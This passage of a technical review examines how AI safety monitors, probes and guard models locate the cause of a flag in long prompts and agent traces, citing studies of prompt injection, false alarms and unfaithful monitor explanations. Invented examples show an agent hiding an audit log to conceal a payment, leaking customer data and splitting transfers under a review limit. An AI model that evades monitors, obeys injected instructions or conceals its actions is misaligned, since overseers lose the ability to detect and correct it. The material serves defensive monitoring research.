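McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these three rules did well because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only these rules use every token. Maximum pooling did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to indicate the stakes. Last-token pooling did poorly throughout, although the last token's activation can draw on the entire conversation. Sarfati and colleagues explain that an activation contains context only in "compressed and filtered" form, so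 pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

Some of the probe's errors came from shortcuts. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Harmless text could also hide a harmful request. The score fell when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary came before a request for instructions for harassing people on the streets.

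### Prompts with close to a million tokens

Google DeepMind ran into a more extreme version of the Barcelona problem when it developed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with a request placed before, after or between large amounts of program code. The table gives the error rates on these long prompts.

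| Probe | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Rolling windows of ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed almost nine in ten attacks, although they write that it suffers from "overtriggering" on long contexts. The likely cause of the misses is dilution, since softmax weights have to shrink as a text gets longer, and the paper gives dilution as a reason for replacing the softmax. Attention pooling can handle long prompts if the training data include them, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

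MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum. The probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives $y_j$. It then has $H$ heads, each with its own direction $v_h$, and adds up their highest values:

$$z = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j$$

Each head contributes exactly one token, however long the prompt is. With ten heads, at most ten of 900,000 tokens can receive credit, so the map is even sparser than MalConv's. These tokens may also come from unrelated parts of the prompt. One head could peak at a password in a configuration file and another at the word "exploit" in a comment, and their combined score could cross the threshold even if no single passage were suspicious.

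Maximum pooling avoids dilution but gives long harmless text more chances to produce a high score. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger a flag, and token scores are independent. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance. Real token scores aren't independent, but this effect could explain the high false alarm rates of several MultiMax probes. The researchers set the thresholds using short prompts, where such false alarms would be rare.

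Their selected probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens before it takes the maximum. For one head, the formula is

$$z = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\; v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

The probe normalizes its attention weights within each window of ten tokens, so code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute them. If the weights are equal, one token with a value of 6 among nine zeros averages 0.6, while ten tokens with a value of 2 average 2. A short burst of noise therefore counts for less than a suspicious phrase. However, a single noisy token can still produce a high score if the probe puts nearly all of the window's weight on it.

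The selected probe missed 3.0 percent of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 87.9 percent for the plain attention probe, and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of harmless ones. The improvement was much smaller for short attacks, where the miss rate fell from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, and for attacks that another model had disguised as stories, where it fell from 43.4 to 42.5 percent. Using MultiMax only after training the rolling-window probe gave a slightly lower but more uncertain overall error, so the researchers preferred to keep the windows.

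The ten-token window is also easier for a reviewer to use than a set of separate maxima, because it highlights a phrase. However, the researchers measured whether the probes flagged the right prompts, not whether the top window contained the harmful request. They could have checked this easily, because they knew where they had inserted the requests.

### Scores computed while the model writes

The Gemini probes examined only prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to monitor Claude's answers as Claude writes them, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The training labels cover whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange that begins harmlessly is labeled "harmful" from the first token.

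Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless beginning, and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared part. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss. They first average the token scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$, and then give the error at position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

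where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions where the probe is confident that the text is harmless have almost no weight, so low scores before the harm begins cost it nothing. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

This should make the start of a highlight more meaningful than under ordinary training, because the probe isn't rewarded for raising its score early. The end is less meaningful, because once the probe scores one place in a harmful exchange highly, marking the rest does little to lower the loss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous version of the system, mentions the extreme case, where the highest score so far serves as the prediction. Only the top token then has a gradient, as with MalConv's filters, and training can become unstable. Training for that version began with a separate loss for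 each token and gradually shifted to a loss on the maximum score.

Averaging also shifts the highlight later in the text. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score 4, and the threshold is 0. The average over 16 tokens crosses the threshold at the sixth harmful token and stays above it for ten tokens after the harmful passage ends. A reviewer should therefore look at the raw token scores, or at least start reading 16 tokens before the flag appeared. When the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, which also lags behind the text.

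In a test on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. For the exchanges passed on, the final score is 55 percent of the probe's score plus 45 percent of the larger classifier's. A map of the probe explains only the probe's share of that score, so if the probe contributed little to a flag, the darkest tokens on the map may be irrelevant.

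### Probes trained on marked tokens

All of these probes learn from labels for whole texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes on labels for individual tokens, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. To produce the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each detail and marked whether it found support.

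The marked passages are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. The training loss therefore combines one term for every token with another for the highest score in each marked passage:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss that byte classifiers commonly use. $p_i$ is the probe's probability for token $i$, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of tokens and passages, and $w_i$ gives tokens inside marked passages ten times the weight of others. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe first learns to mark whole passages and then concentrates on the most informative token in each.

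On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the language model had 0.90. The best-known alternative generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its AUC was 0.71. The better probe found 72 percent of the invented details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ones. These figures measure whether the highlights are in the right places, unlike the accuracy of the whole-text probes. They cover only the marked details, though, so a highlight on ordinary words between them doesn't count as an error.

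The labels are also imperfect. When Claude annotated 100 passages with planted errors, it caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged details. Some errors have no obvious token to mark. If an answer names a real scientist and a real university but wrongly claims that the scientist worked there, only the relationship is false. Harmful actions can have the same problem, as when an agent sends a genuine file to a genuine address that shouldn't have it.

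*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also trains on token labels but replaces the single direction with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns. Its scores can be shown in the same kind of heatmap, but each score is no longer a simple sum over the numbers in the activation.

### Identical words with different scores

A token's probe score can differ from one text to another, unlike the scores of the bytes in a MalConv window. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows this with prompts that tell Llama-3.1-8B to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same words from the assistant. In the paper's heatmaps, the colours on the assistant's words differ between the two versions. Only the instruction can explain the difference, but the heatmaps leave it uncoloured.

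They also tested their probes on 27 scenarios in which an assistant gives the same answer in two different situations. In one scenario, the assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Four of the five probes had AUCs above 0.95, even though they scored only the answers, which were identical. A reviewer who examined only the highlighted answer could not tell whether it was a lie, because the relevant fact is in the system prompt.

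Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling, but not max pooling. For each pooling rule, the table gives the AUC of the best probe on data unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.696 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| High stakes | 0.687 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Averaging over tokens worked best for detecting high stakes, where the evidence is spread over the conversation. In the sycophancy task, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the replies all follow the same template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. In one example, the attention probe put 38 percent of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim. The last-token probe did better still, and in the printed examples the last token of the reply appears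 to be the full stop. The activation there reflects the answer before it, but a reviewer would learn very little from a heatmap that highlights the full stop.

None of these studies measured how often a probe's top token is punctuation or comes after the harmful passage. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) offers related evidence from probes that identify the relationship between two things mentioned in a text. It traced each prediction back to the input tokens and found that the tokens given the most credit only weakly matched the words that best indicate the relationship.

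### Tracing a late highlight to its cause

To find the cause of a flag, a reviewer can remove earlier sentences and run the language model again. Suppose an agent ends its work with this message:

1. "The nightly backup finished without errors."
2. "The audit log would have shown the payment, so I moved it to a folder that empties itself at midnight."
3. "The monthly report is in your inbox."
4. "That problem is now gone for good."

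In this example, which uses invented numbers, a probe with maximum pooling and a threshold of 1.5 flags the message. The highest-scoring token is the full stop at the end of the fourth sentence, with a score of 3.2. The table shows the highest token score in each sentence after the reviewer removes one sentence at a time.

| Removed | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
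| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Sentence 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.2 | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | – | 0.9 |

Removing the fourth sentence clears the flag, so the highlight passes an ordinary removal test. But removing the second sentence also clears it, and the fourth sentence's own score drops from 3.2 to 0.3 although its words haven't changed. Its high score therefore came from the second sentence, where the agent describes hiding the evidence. Without the fourth sentence, though, the probe would have missed the problem.

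The reviewer has to run the language model again after each removal. Deleting a token's score from the pool without recomputing the activations would only show which token had the next-highest score. In the example, deleting all the second sentence's scores this way would leave the maximum at 3.2, because the fourth sentence's activations would still contain information from the second.

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so removing a sentence can't change the scores before it. The program can reuse the activations from before the removed sentence and recompute only what follows. Text after a high score can't have caused it, so in a long trace the reviewer can find the first position where the score crosses the threshold and ignore everything later. The reviewer can then remove large blocks of the earlier text before narrowing the search to sentences.

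Deleting the second sentence leaves "that problem" with nothing to refer to, which alone could change the score. Replacing the sentence with a harmless one, such as "The printer had a paper jam, so I cleared it", avoids this. If the score stays low with several such replacements, the hidden audit log is a more convincing explanation than the broken reference.

Sarfati and colleagues used the same procedure on a model that forecasts events from news articles. They removed one article at a time and measured the changes in the forecast, a probe's output, and the model's written reasoning. The change in the forecast correlated more strongly with the change in the probe's output (0.57) than with the change in the reasoning (0.22). In 23 percent of the cases where an article had a large influence, removing it changed the forecast but not the reasoning. At least in this setting, recomputing a probe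 can therefore reveal an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out.

### Text the agent has read and actions it will take

A reviewer who traces a high score to the right passage may still not know what the score means. Agents read emails, web pages and other content in which an attacker can plant instructions. A probe could react because the agent has read such an instruction or because the agent is about to follow it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) calls the first case exposure and the second commitment.

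Sinha tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions hidden in the material an agent works with. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Qwen2.5-7B called an unsafe tool in 141 test cases, ignored the attack in 99, and faced no attack in 40. Sinha trained a probe to separate the unsafe cases from the rest, using only the activation at the last token before each decision.

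The probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the agent acted. It also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the attack, and 18 of the 40 clean ones. It had mostly learned to detect that an attack was present, but it would have looked perfect if judged only by how many unsafe actions it caught in advance.

Sinha then trained new probes only on cases that contained an attack, so that exposure could no longer separate the two classes. The table gives the AUC for three language models, with the original training in the first two columns of results and the new training in the last.

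| Model | Attacked but safe, against clean | Unsafe, against attacked but safe | The same, after new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

With the original training, the Qwen probe mainly learned to detect exposure, while the OLMo probe learned to detect both exposure and commitment. The Mistral probe scored clean cases higher than attacked cases that stayed safe. Most of Mistral's safe training cases contained an attack, so the probe may have learned to treat signs of an ignored attack as evidence of safety. The same training recipe can therefore produce probes whose scores mean different things.

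Part of the improvement in the last column comes from a better type of probe. With the same type of probe before and after, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A text classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on the same attacked cases, also reached 0.855, so the activations gave no clear advantage in predicting what Qwen would do. Some combinations of task and hidden instruction may be more likely to succeed, and the visible text is enough to recognise them. All three models are small, the cases have only three steps, and the attackers didn't try to evade the probe.

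Sinha also cites Fomin and colleagues (2026), whose probe perfectly separated its two training situations but didn't fire in any of the 143 contexts they checked. Sinha suggests that the choice of training cases could explain such failures, but did not rerun that experiment.

To tell whether the probe flagged the agent for reading a hidden instruction or for deciding to obey it, a reviewer can compare the score with scores from other runs in which the agent read the same instruction and ignored it. If those runs score about as high, the flag shows only that the agent read the instruction, and the reviewer has to check its tool calls to see whether it obeyed. Removing the instruction and recomputing the score can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent then has nothing to read or obey and the score should fall in both.

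## Finding the trigger when the monitor is a language model reading the trace

A language model monitor can name the step it flagged in a trace, which a probe can't do. A reviewer can get a location from such a monitor in three ways. First, the monitor can name the step or quote the passage in its reply, which takes a single reading of the trace. Second, it can judge each step separately, so that each flag comes with a location. If it rereads everything up to the current step each time, a trace of 100 equally long steps takes about fifty times as much reading as a single pass, unless the software reuses earlier computation. Third, an attribution method can treat the monitor like any other classifier and attribute its verdict to parts of the text.

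Only the attribution method is meant to measure what the verdict depended on. When the monitor's output names a step as the trigger, that is the monitor's explanation of its verdict, and the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

### Why the quoted reason may not be the cause

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the cause of a flag is known. Seven monitors looked for the first false step in 50 error-free solutions to physics problems. When they were given a false answer key that the prompt described as correct, the share of flagged solutions rose by 58 percentage points. The solutions hadn't changed, so the false key must have caused the new flags. But in 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a step inside the reasoning as the error, not the conclusion that contradicted the key. A reviewer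 who relied on the monitor's reply in those cases would have checked a correct step.

A false key could also hide real errors. In 177 cases, a monitor without a key found the exact step with the error. When given a key that matched the solution's wrong answer, the monitor passed the solution in 98 of these cases. Agent traces often end with a message reporting success, which might influence a monitor in the same way, though Yeadon and colleagues didn't test this.

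Further evidence comes from guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and responses as harmful or harmless. Some write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small model with and without such reasoning on the same 127,465 examples, and the F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When a guard wrote new reasoning for the same input, its majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of inputs. A probe could also predict the verdict from the guard's activations near the start of the reasoning.

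These results suggest that the verdict is mostly settled before the guard generates its reasoning. The reasoning could still be right, because the guard may quote the same harmful sentence that triggered the verdict. But the quote alone doesn't show that the sentence affected the verdict. Na's inputs were also short, and reasoning may have more influence on the verdict when the evidence is scattered over a long trace.

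Asking people whether an explanation is convincing doesn't solve the problem. In *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the guard reasons in internal states that nobody can read, and a second model writes an explanation on request. A judge model accepted 87.73 percent of the explanations for the largest guard, and still accepted 83.75 percent when the second model saw the conversation but not the guard's internal states. An explanation can therefore look acceptable even if its writer had no information about how the guard decided. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on 94.8 percent of a sample, so they would probably have been almost as easy to convince.

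Some explanations even describe things that aren't in the input. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked the visual facts that guard models cited when classifying images with text. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a simple prompt, the image did not support 19 to 27 percent of these facts on average, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a more elaborate method raised accuracy from 66.4 to 72.0 percent but lowered the share of supported facts from 73.3 to 63.9 percent. *RFEval* (2026) likewise found no reliable link between a reasoning model's accuracy and whether its answers follow from its stated reasoning. A monitor's record of correct flags is therefore weak evidence that its quotes are accurate.

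*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate whether a guard's decisions follow from its rationales. For a single flag, the reviewer can treat the passage the monitor quotes as a hypothesis about the trigger. After confirming that the passage is in the trace, the reviewer replaces it with neutral text and reruns the monitor, several times if its verdicts vary.

### TracLLM: searching in groups

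If the quoted passage turns out not to matter, the reviewer has to search the rest of the trace. Two methods from 2025 do a similar search for the texts in a language model's context that led to its answer. A typical case is a wrong answer caused by an instruction that an attacker hid in a document.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measure the probability that the model gives the same answer when it sees only some of the texts. Testing every text in this way is slow, so TracLLM tests groups:

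1. It halves the list of texts repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of texts it should return.
2. It scores each group's contribution to the answer.
3. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and discards the others.
4. It halves the remaining groups and returns to the second step, until every group it keeps is a single text.

With 200 texts and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It needs at most six rounds and 58 group scores, compared with 200 scores if it scored every text separately. The reduction is larger for longer contexts, because doubling the number of texts adds only one round.

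TracLLM can compute the scores by Shapley sampling, by occlusion, or by showing the model one group alone. Its one change to Shapley sampling is to average only the highest 20 percent of each text's contributions. Suppose a text matters only when another text is already present, and it contributes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9 in five random orders. The ordinary average is 0.18, but TracLLM's is 0.9. TracLLM then runs the search with several scoring methods and uses each text's highest score. A text therefore ranks high if any one method gives it a high score, but a single method's mistake can also push a harmless text up the list.

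Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if $K$ is at least the number of these texts and the answer requires either all of them or only one, no matter which. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as an answer that requires one text and either of two others.

### AttnTrace: reading attention weights

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, avoid most of the repeated runs by using attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For each token $i$ in the context, let $A_i$ be its attention weight averaged over all layers, all attention heads and all tokens of the answer. A simple method would average $A_i$ over each text, but the weight is concentrated on a few tokens, often full stops. AttnTrace therefore averages only the highest $k$ weights in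 each text:

$$e(C, t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in R_t} A_i$$

Here $C$ is the context, $t$ is a text in it, and $R_t$ is the set of the $k$ tokens with the highest weights in that text. The default is $k = 5$.

Several texts that push the model towards the same answer also have to share the attention, which makes each one look less important. This is the same dilution that affects softmax pooling in probes. AttnTrace reduces it by drawing $B$ random samples of the texts, each with 40 percent of the context, and averaging the scores:

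$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[t \in C_b]\; e(C_b, t)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t \in C_b]$ is 1 if the sample $C_b$ includes the text $t$ and 0 otherwise. AttnTrace uses 30 samples by default, so it runs 30 forward passes regardless of the number of texts.

### Accuracy and cost of the two methods

Both teams planted malicious texts and checked whether each method's top five results included them. The table shows two of their six datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. In the first, they inserted the same instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. In the second, up to five of the 50 retrieved texts contained false information, and precision and recall were equal.

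| Method | Precision, instructions | Recall, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Occlusion of one text | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
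| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Asking the model to cite its sources worked badly for injected instructions, so reviewers have reason to be cautious about relying on a monitor's quotes. But the model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old, and current models would probably cite more reliably. Occlusion failed because the instruction was duplicated.

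On the injected instructions, TracLLM did no better than showing the model each text alone, which took about a hundredth of the time. Each instruction was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer, so searching for combinations did not help. The search matters when two texts produce the wrong answer only together. In a test with such pairs, TracLLM found 98 percent of the planted instructions and 91 percent of the planted false texts. AttnTrace found 98 and 99 percent, respectively.

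High attention doesn't prove influence, so Wang, Geng and colleagues also ran a removal test. With three copies of the instruction in each document, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time. After they removed the five passages AttnTrace ranked highest, it succeeded 1 percent of the time.

### Tracing a flag instead of an answer

A flag gives these methods less to work with than an answer does. A model is unlikely to produce a particular wrong date unless something in the context suggests it, but a monitor may produce the word "harmful" for many reasons, including a general tendency to flag. The score should therefore compare the two possible verdicts. For a subset $S$ of the trace's steps, a suitable score is

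$$F(S) = \log\frac{p(\text{flag} \mid S)}{p(\text{no flag} \mid S)}.$$

The reviewer should also compute $F$ for a trace with every step replaced by neutral text. If the monitor still flags it, the cause may be the monitor's prompt or its general tendency to flag traces.

If the monitor's written reasoning quotes a suspicious command before the verdict, the verdict may depend more on the quote than on the original command. Removing the command from the trace while keeping the old reasoning would then barely change the verdict. The monitor should either write new reasoning after each removal or give its verdict without reasoning first. The second option is a good substitute only for monitors like Na's guards, whose reasoning rarely changes the verdict.

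The steps of a trace also depend on each other more than retrieved documents do. Showing the monitor a random 40 percent of an agent's steps would separate many calls from their results, which alone can change the score. Showing it a single step can also distort the score, because a command that deletes a folder looks alarming without the user's earlier request for it. Keeping each call with its result and replacing the other steps with short neutral summaries would help, but neither team tested its method on flags.

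Finding the step that caused the flag may not explain why the agent took it. Suppose the monitor flags a trace because the agent emailed a password at step 40. Tracing the flag through the monitor leads to step 40. To learn why the agent sent the password, the reviewer has to trace the email through the agent's own model, which might lead to an instruction on a web page from step 12. TracLLM and AttnTrace were built for a similar task. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested AttnTrace on a healthcare agent with poisoned entries in its memory and report high precision and recall.

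Outside reviewers often can't see a commercial model's probabilities or attention weights. Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers from GPT-5 and other closed models back to the passages behind them. With three injected instructions per document, this method found 92 percent of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers. It works when the same text would influence both models. Using it to explain a flag is riskier, because the two models may flag different parts of the same trace.

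At the speeds in the table, tracing 1,000 flags on texts of 11,000 words would take TracLLM about 112 hours and AttnTrace about six. AttnTrace is also fast enough to run before detection. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, flagged every clean document in one test of long inputs. Given only the three passages AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6 percent of clean documents and missed between 0 and 21 percent of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

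### How often monitors find the right step

Yeadon and colleagues measured how well monitors locate errors that nobody planted. Three language models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions. Two language models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, did the same for all 237. The lead author resolved disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. Even labeling the errors is hard, as the physicists and the models agreed only 51 percent of the time when both named a step.

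Eight monitors then read the solutions without an answer key. The table gives their average results.

| | Whole solution at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for "contains an error" | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Error missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |

When given the whole solution, the monitors flagged about 62 percent of the faulty solutions but named the right step in only 26 percent. They flagged a later step in 21 percent and an earlier one in 15 percent. When also given a correct answer key, they named the right step in 38 percent, but late flags became more common too. A reviewer should therefore check the named step and read backwards from it.

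In the step-by-step condition, the monitor couldn't see later steps, so the lower scores don't isolate the effect of judging steps separately. This condition is closer to monitoring an agent while it works, when later steps don't exist yet.

### A flag on any step

Yeadon and colleagues counted a solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any of its steps. If a flagged step scores 1 and any other step scores 0, the solution's score is its highest step score, which is maximum pooling over steps instead of windows. As with probes on long prompts, each harmless step adds a chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability $q$ and its errors are independent, it flags a clean trace of $n$ steps with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$.

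| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A monitor that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless steps would therefore flag 87 percent of clean 100-step traces. Requiring two flagged steps lowers this to 60 percent, and requiring five lowers it to 5 percent, but the monitor would then miss an agent that takes only one harmful step.

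False alarms also make the trigger harder to locate. Suppose the harmful action is at step 60 and the monitor always flags it. With a 2 percent false-alarm rate on each step, there is a 70 percent chance that the monitor also flags at least one of the 59 earlier steps. A reviewer who goes to the first flag, as Yeadon and colleagues do in their scoring, will usually start in the wrong place. Ranking the flagged steps by the monitor's confidence would help if that confidence tends to be higher for correct flags than for false alarms.

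In practice, a monitor's false alarms aren't independent. A monitor that misunderstands one tool may flag every call to it in some traces and nothing in others, so more traces have no false alarms than independence would predict. False alarm rates also vary widely between monitors. In the step-by-step test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82 percent of the clean solutions and located 28 percent of the errors exactly. It flagged 92 percent of clean solutions when it read them whole, so judging steps separately isn't the main reason for its false alarms. Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3 percent of clean solutions step by step. If those solutions had ten steps each and its false alarms were independent, its rate per step would be about 0.3 percent, and it would still flag 29 percent of clean traces with 100 steps.

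### Which step caused a failure

Research on failed agent runs has produced more data on which step went wrong than research on harmful runs has. The best-known benchmark is Who&When (2025). According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two systems of cooperating agents, and each run is labeled with its earliest critical error. To find the error, a language model can read the whole run at once, go through it step by step, or use binary search, repeatedly picking the half that contains the error. *BLADE* (2026) uses all three methods as baselines.

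*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original step accuracies were 25.5 percent on one part of Who&When and 8.8 percent on the other. Later systems improved on this by training for the task. AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 labeled failures, beat larger models on Who&When. Its labels came from planting faults in runs and from replaying failed runs with changes. *StepFinder* (2026), a small network that treats the run as a sequence, beat the language-model methods it was compared with on both parts of the benchmark. On coding, mathematics and agent tasks, *ASCon* (2026) named the right agent 81.6 percent of the time and the right step 63.9 percent.

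Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually takes many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can have the correct agent but the wrong step. Step accuracy is more useful to a reviewer with a long trace.

Even step accuracy can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents and found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the data. This rule is like a malware map that always marks the code section. It scores well because in most failures the agent gave up without any action having ruined the task, so the label went to the point where it stopped.

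To find real turning points, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On those, the last-step rule was hardly better than chance. They propose reporting a method's lift,

$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position. Several published systems keep a clear lift on some data, but none of the methods they tested had any on runs where the agent gave up.

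For safety flags, the correct step also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if the agent carried it out. *StepSafe* (2026) labels the first observable signal, the boundary, and the last action that someone could still have prevented. Suppose an agent opens a customer file it doesn't need at step 30 and emails parts of it to a stranger at steps 34 and 35. Step 30 is the signal, step 34 is the boundary, and step 35 is the last preventable action. A monitor that identifies step 30 helps stop the agent early, but a benchmark that accepts only step 34 would count that answer as wrong.

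### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes the correct location for a flag is a combination of steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a sales report and share the charts. The agent saves the customer table in the report folder and later creates a public link to the folder so that colleagues can see the charts. Both steps look reasonable alone, but together they publish the customers' data. Removing either step clears the flag, and Shapley values give each half the credit.

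Harm can also accumulate. An agent might make 20 transfers of $900 to the same stranger, each below a $1,000 limit for review, and the monitor might flag totals above $10,000. Removing any one transfer leaves $17,100, which is still flagged, so occlusion gives all 20 a score of zero. The flag clears only after nine are removed. TracLLM with $K = 5$ would return only five of them, and its guarantee wouldn't apply, because any 12 transfers are enough to trigger the flag. The most useful explanation is the total with a list of the transfers.

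Checking each action separately doesn't reliably prevent such harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a system that tried out each proposed action in a sandbox before the agent took it. Some complete runs still ended in safety violations, because what the earlier checks found wasn't used in later decisions.

Step-level datasets tend to leave out traces in which the harm is spread across steps. *StepGuard* (2026) discards any planned scenario without a unique unsafe step when it generates training data. DreamGuard's timing scores exclude traces without a clear boundary. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a monitor can handle spread-out harm.

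*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark in which a monitor looks for decisions by a coding agent that the user should check. One part uses 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor gets only what came before the objection. It has to name the decision and point to the smallest set of evidence that supports it, which may be spread over several places. Each unit of evidence is a paragraph by the agent or a tool call with its result.

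On a scale from 0 to 1, eight current models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for naming the decision and between 0.34 and 0.55 for locating the evidence. Sun and colleagues then grouped each user request with the agent's actions and response, and sorted the groups by task. With the trace in this form, all eight models scored higher for locating the evidence (0.37 to 0.61), and seven scored higher for naming the decision. The grouping uses fixed rules and no language model. The labels depend on what users noticed and objected to, so the benchmark can't test whether monitors find problems that users overlook.

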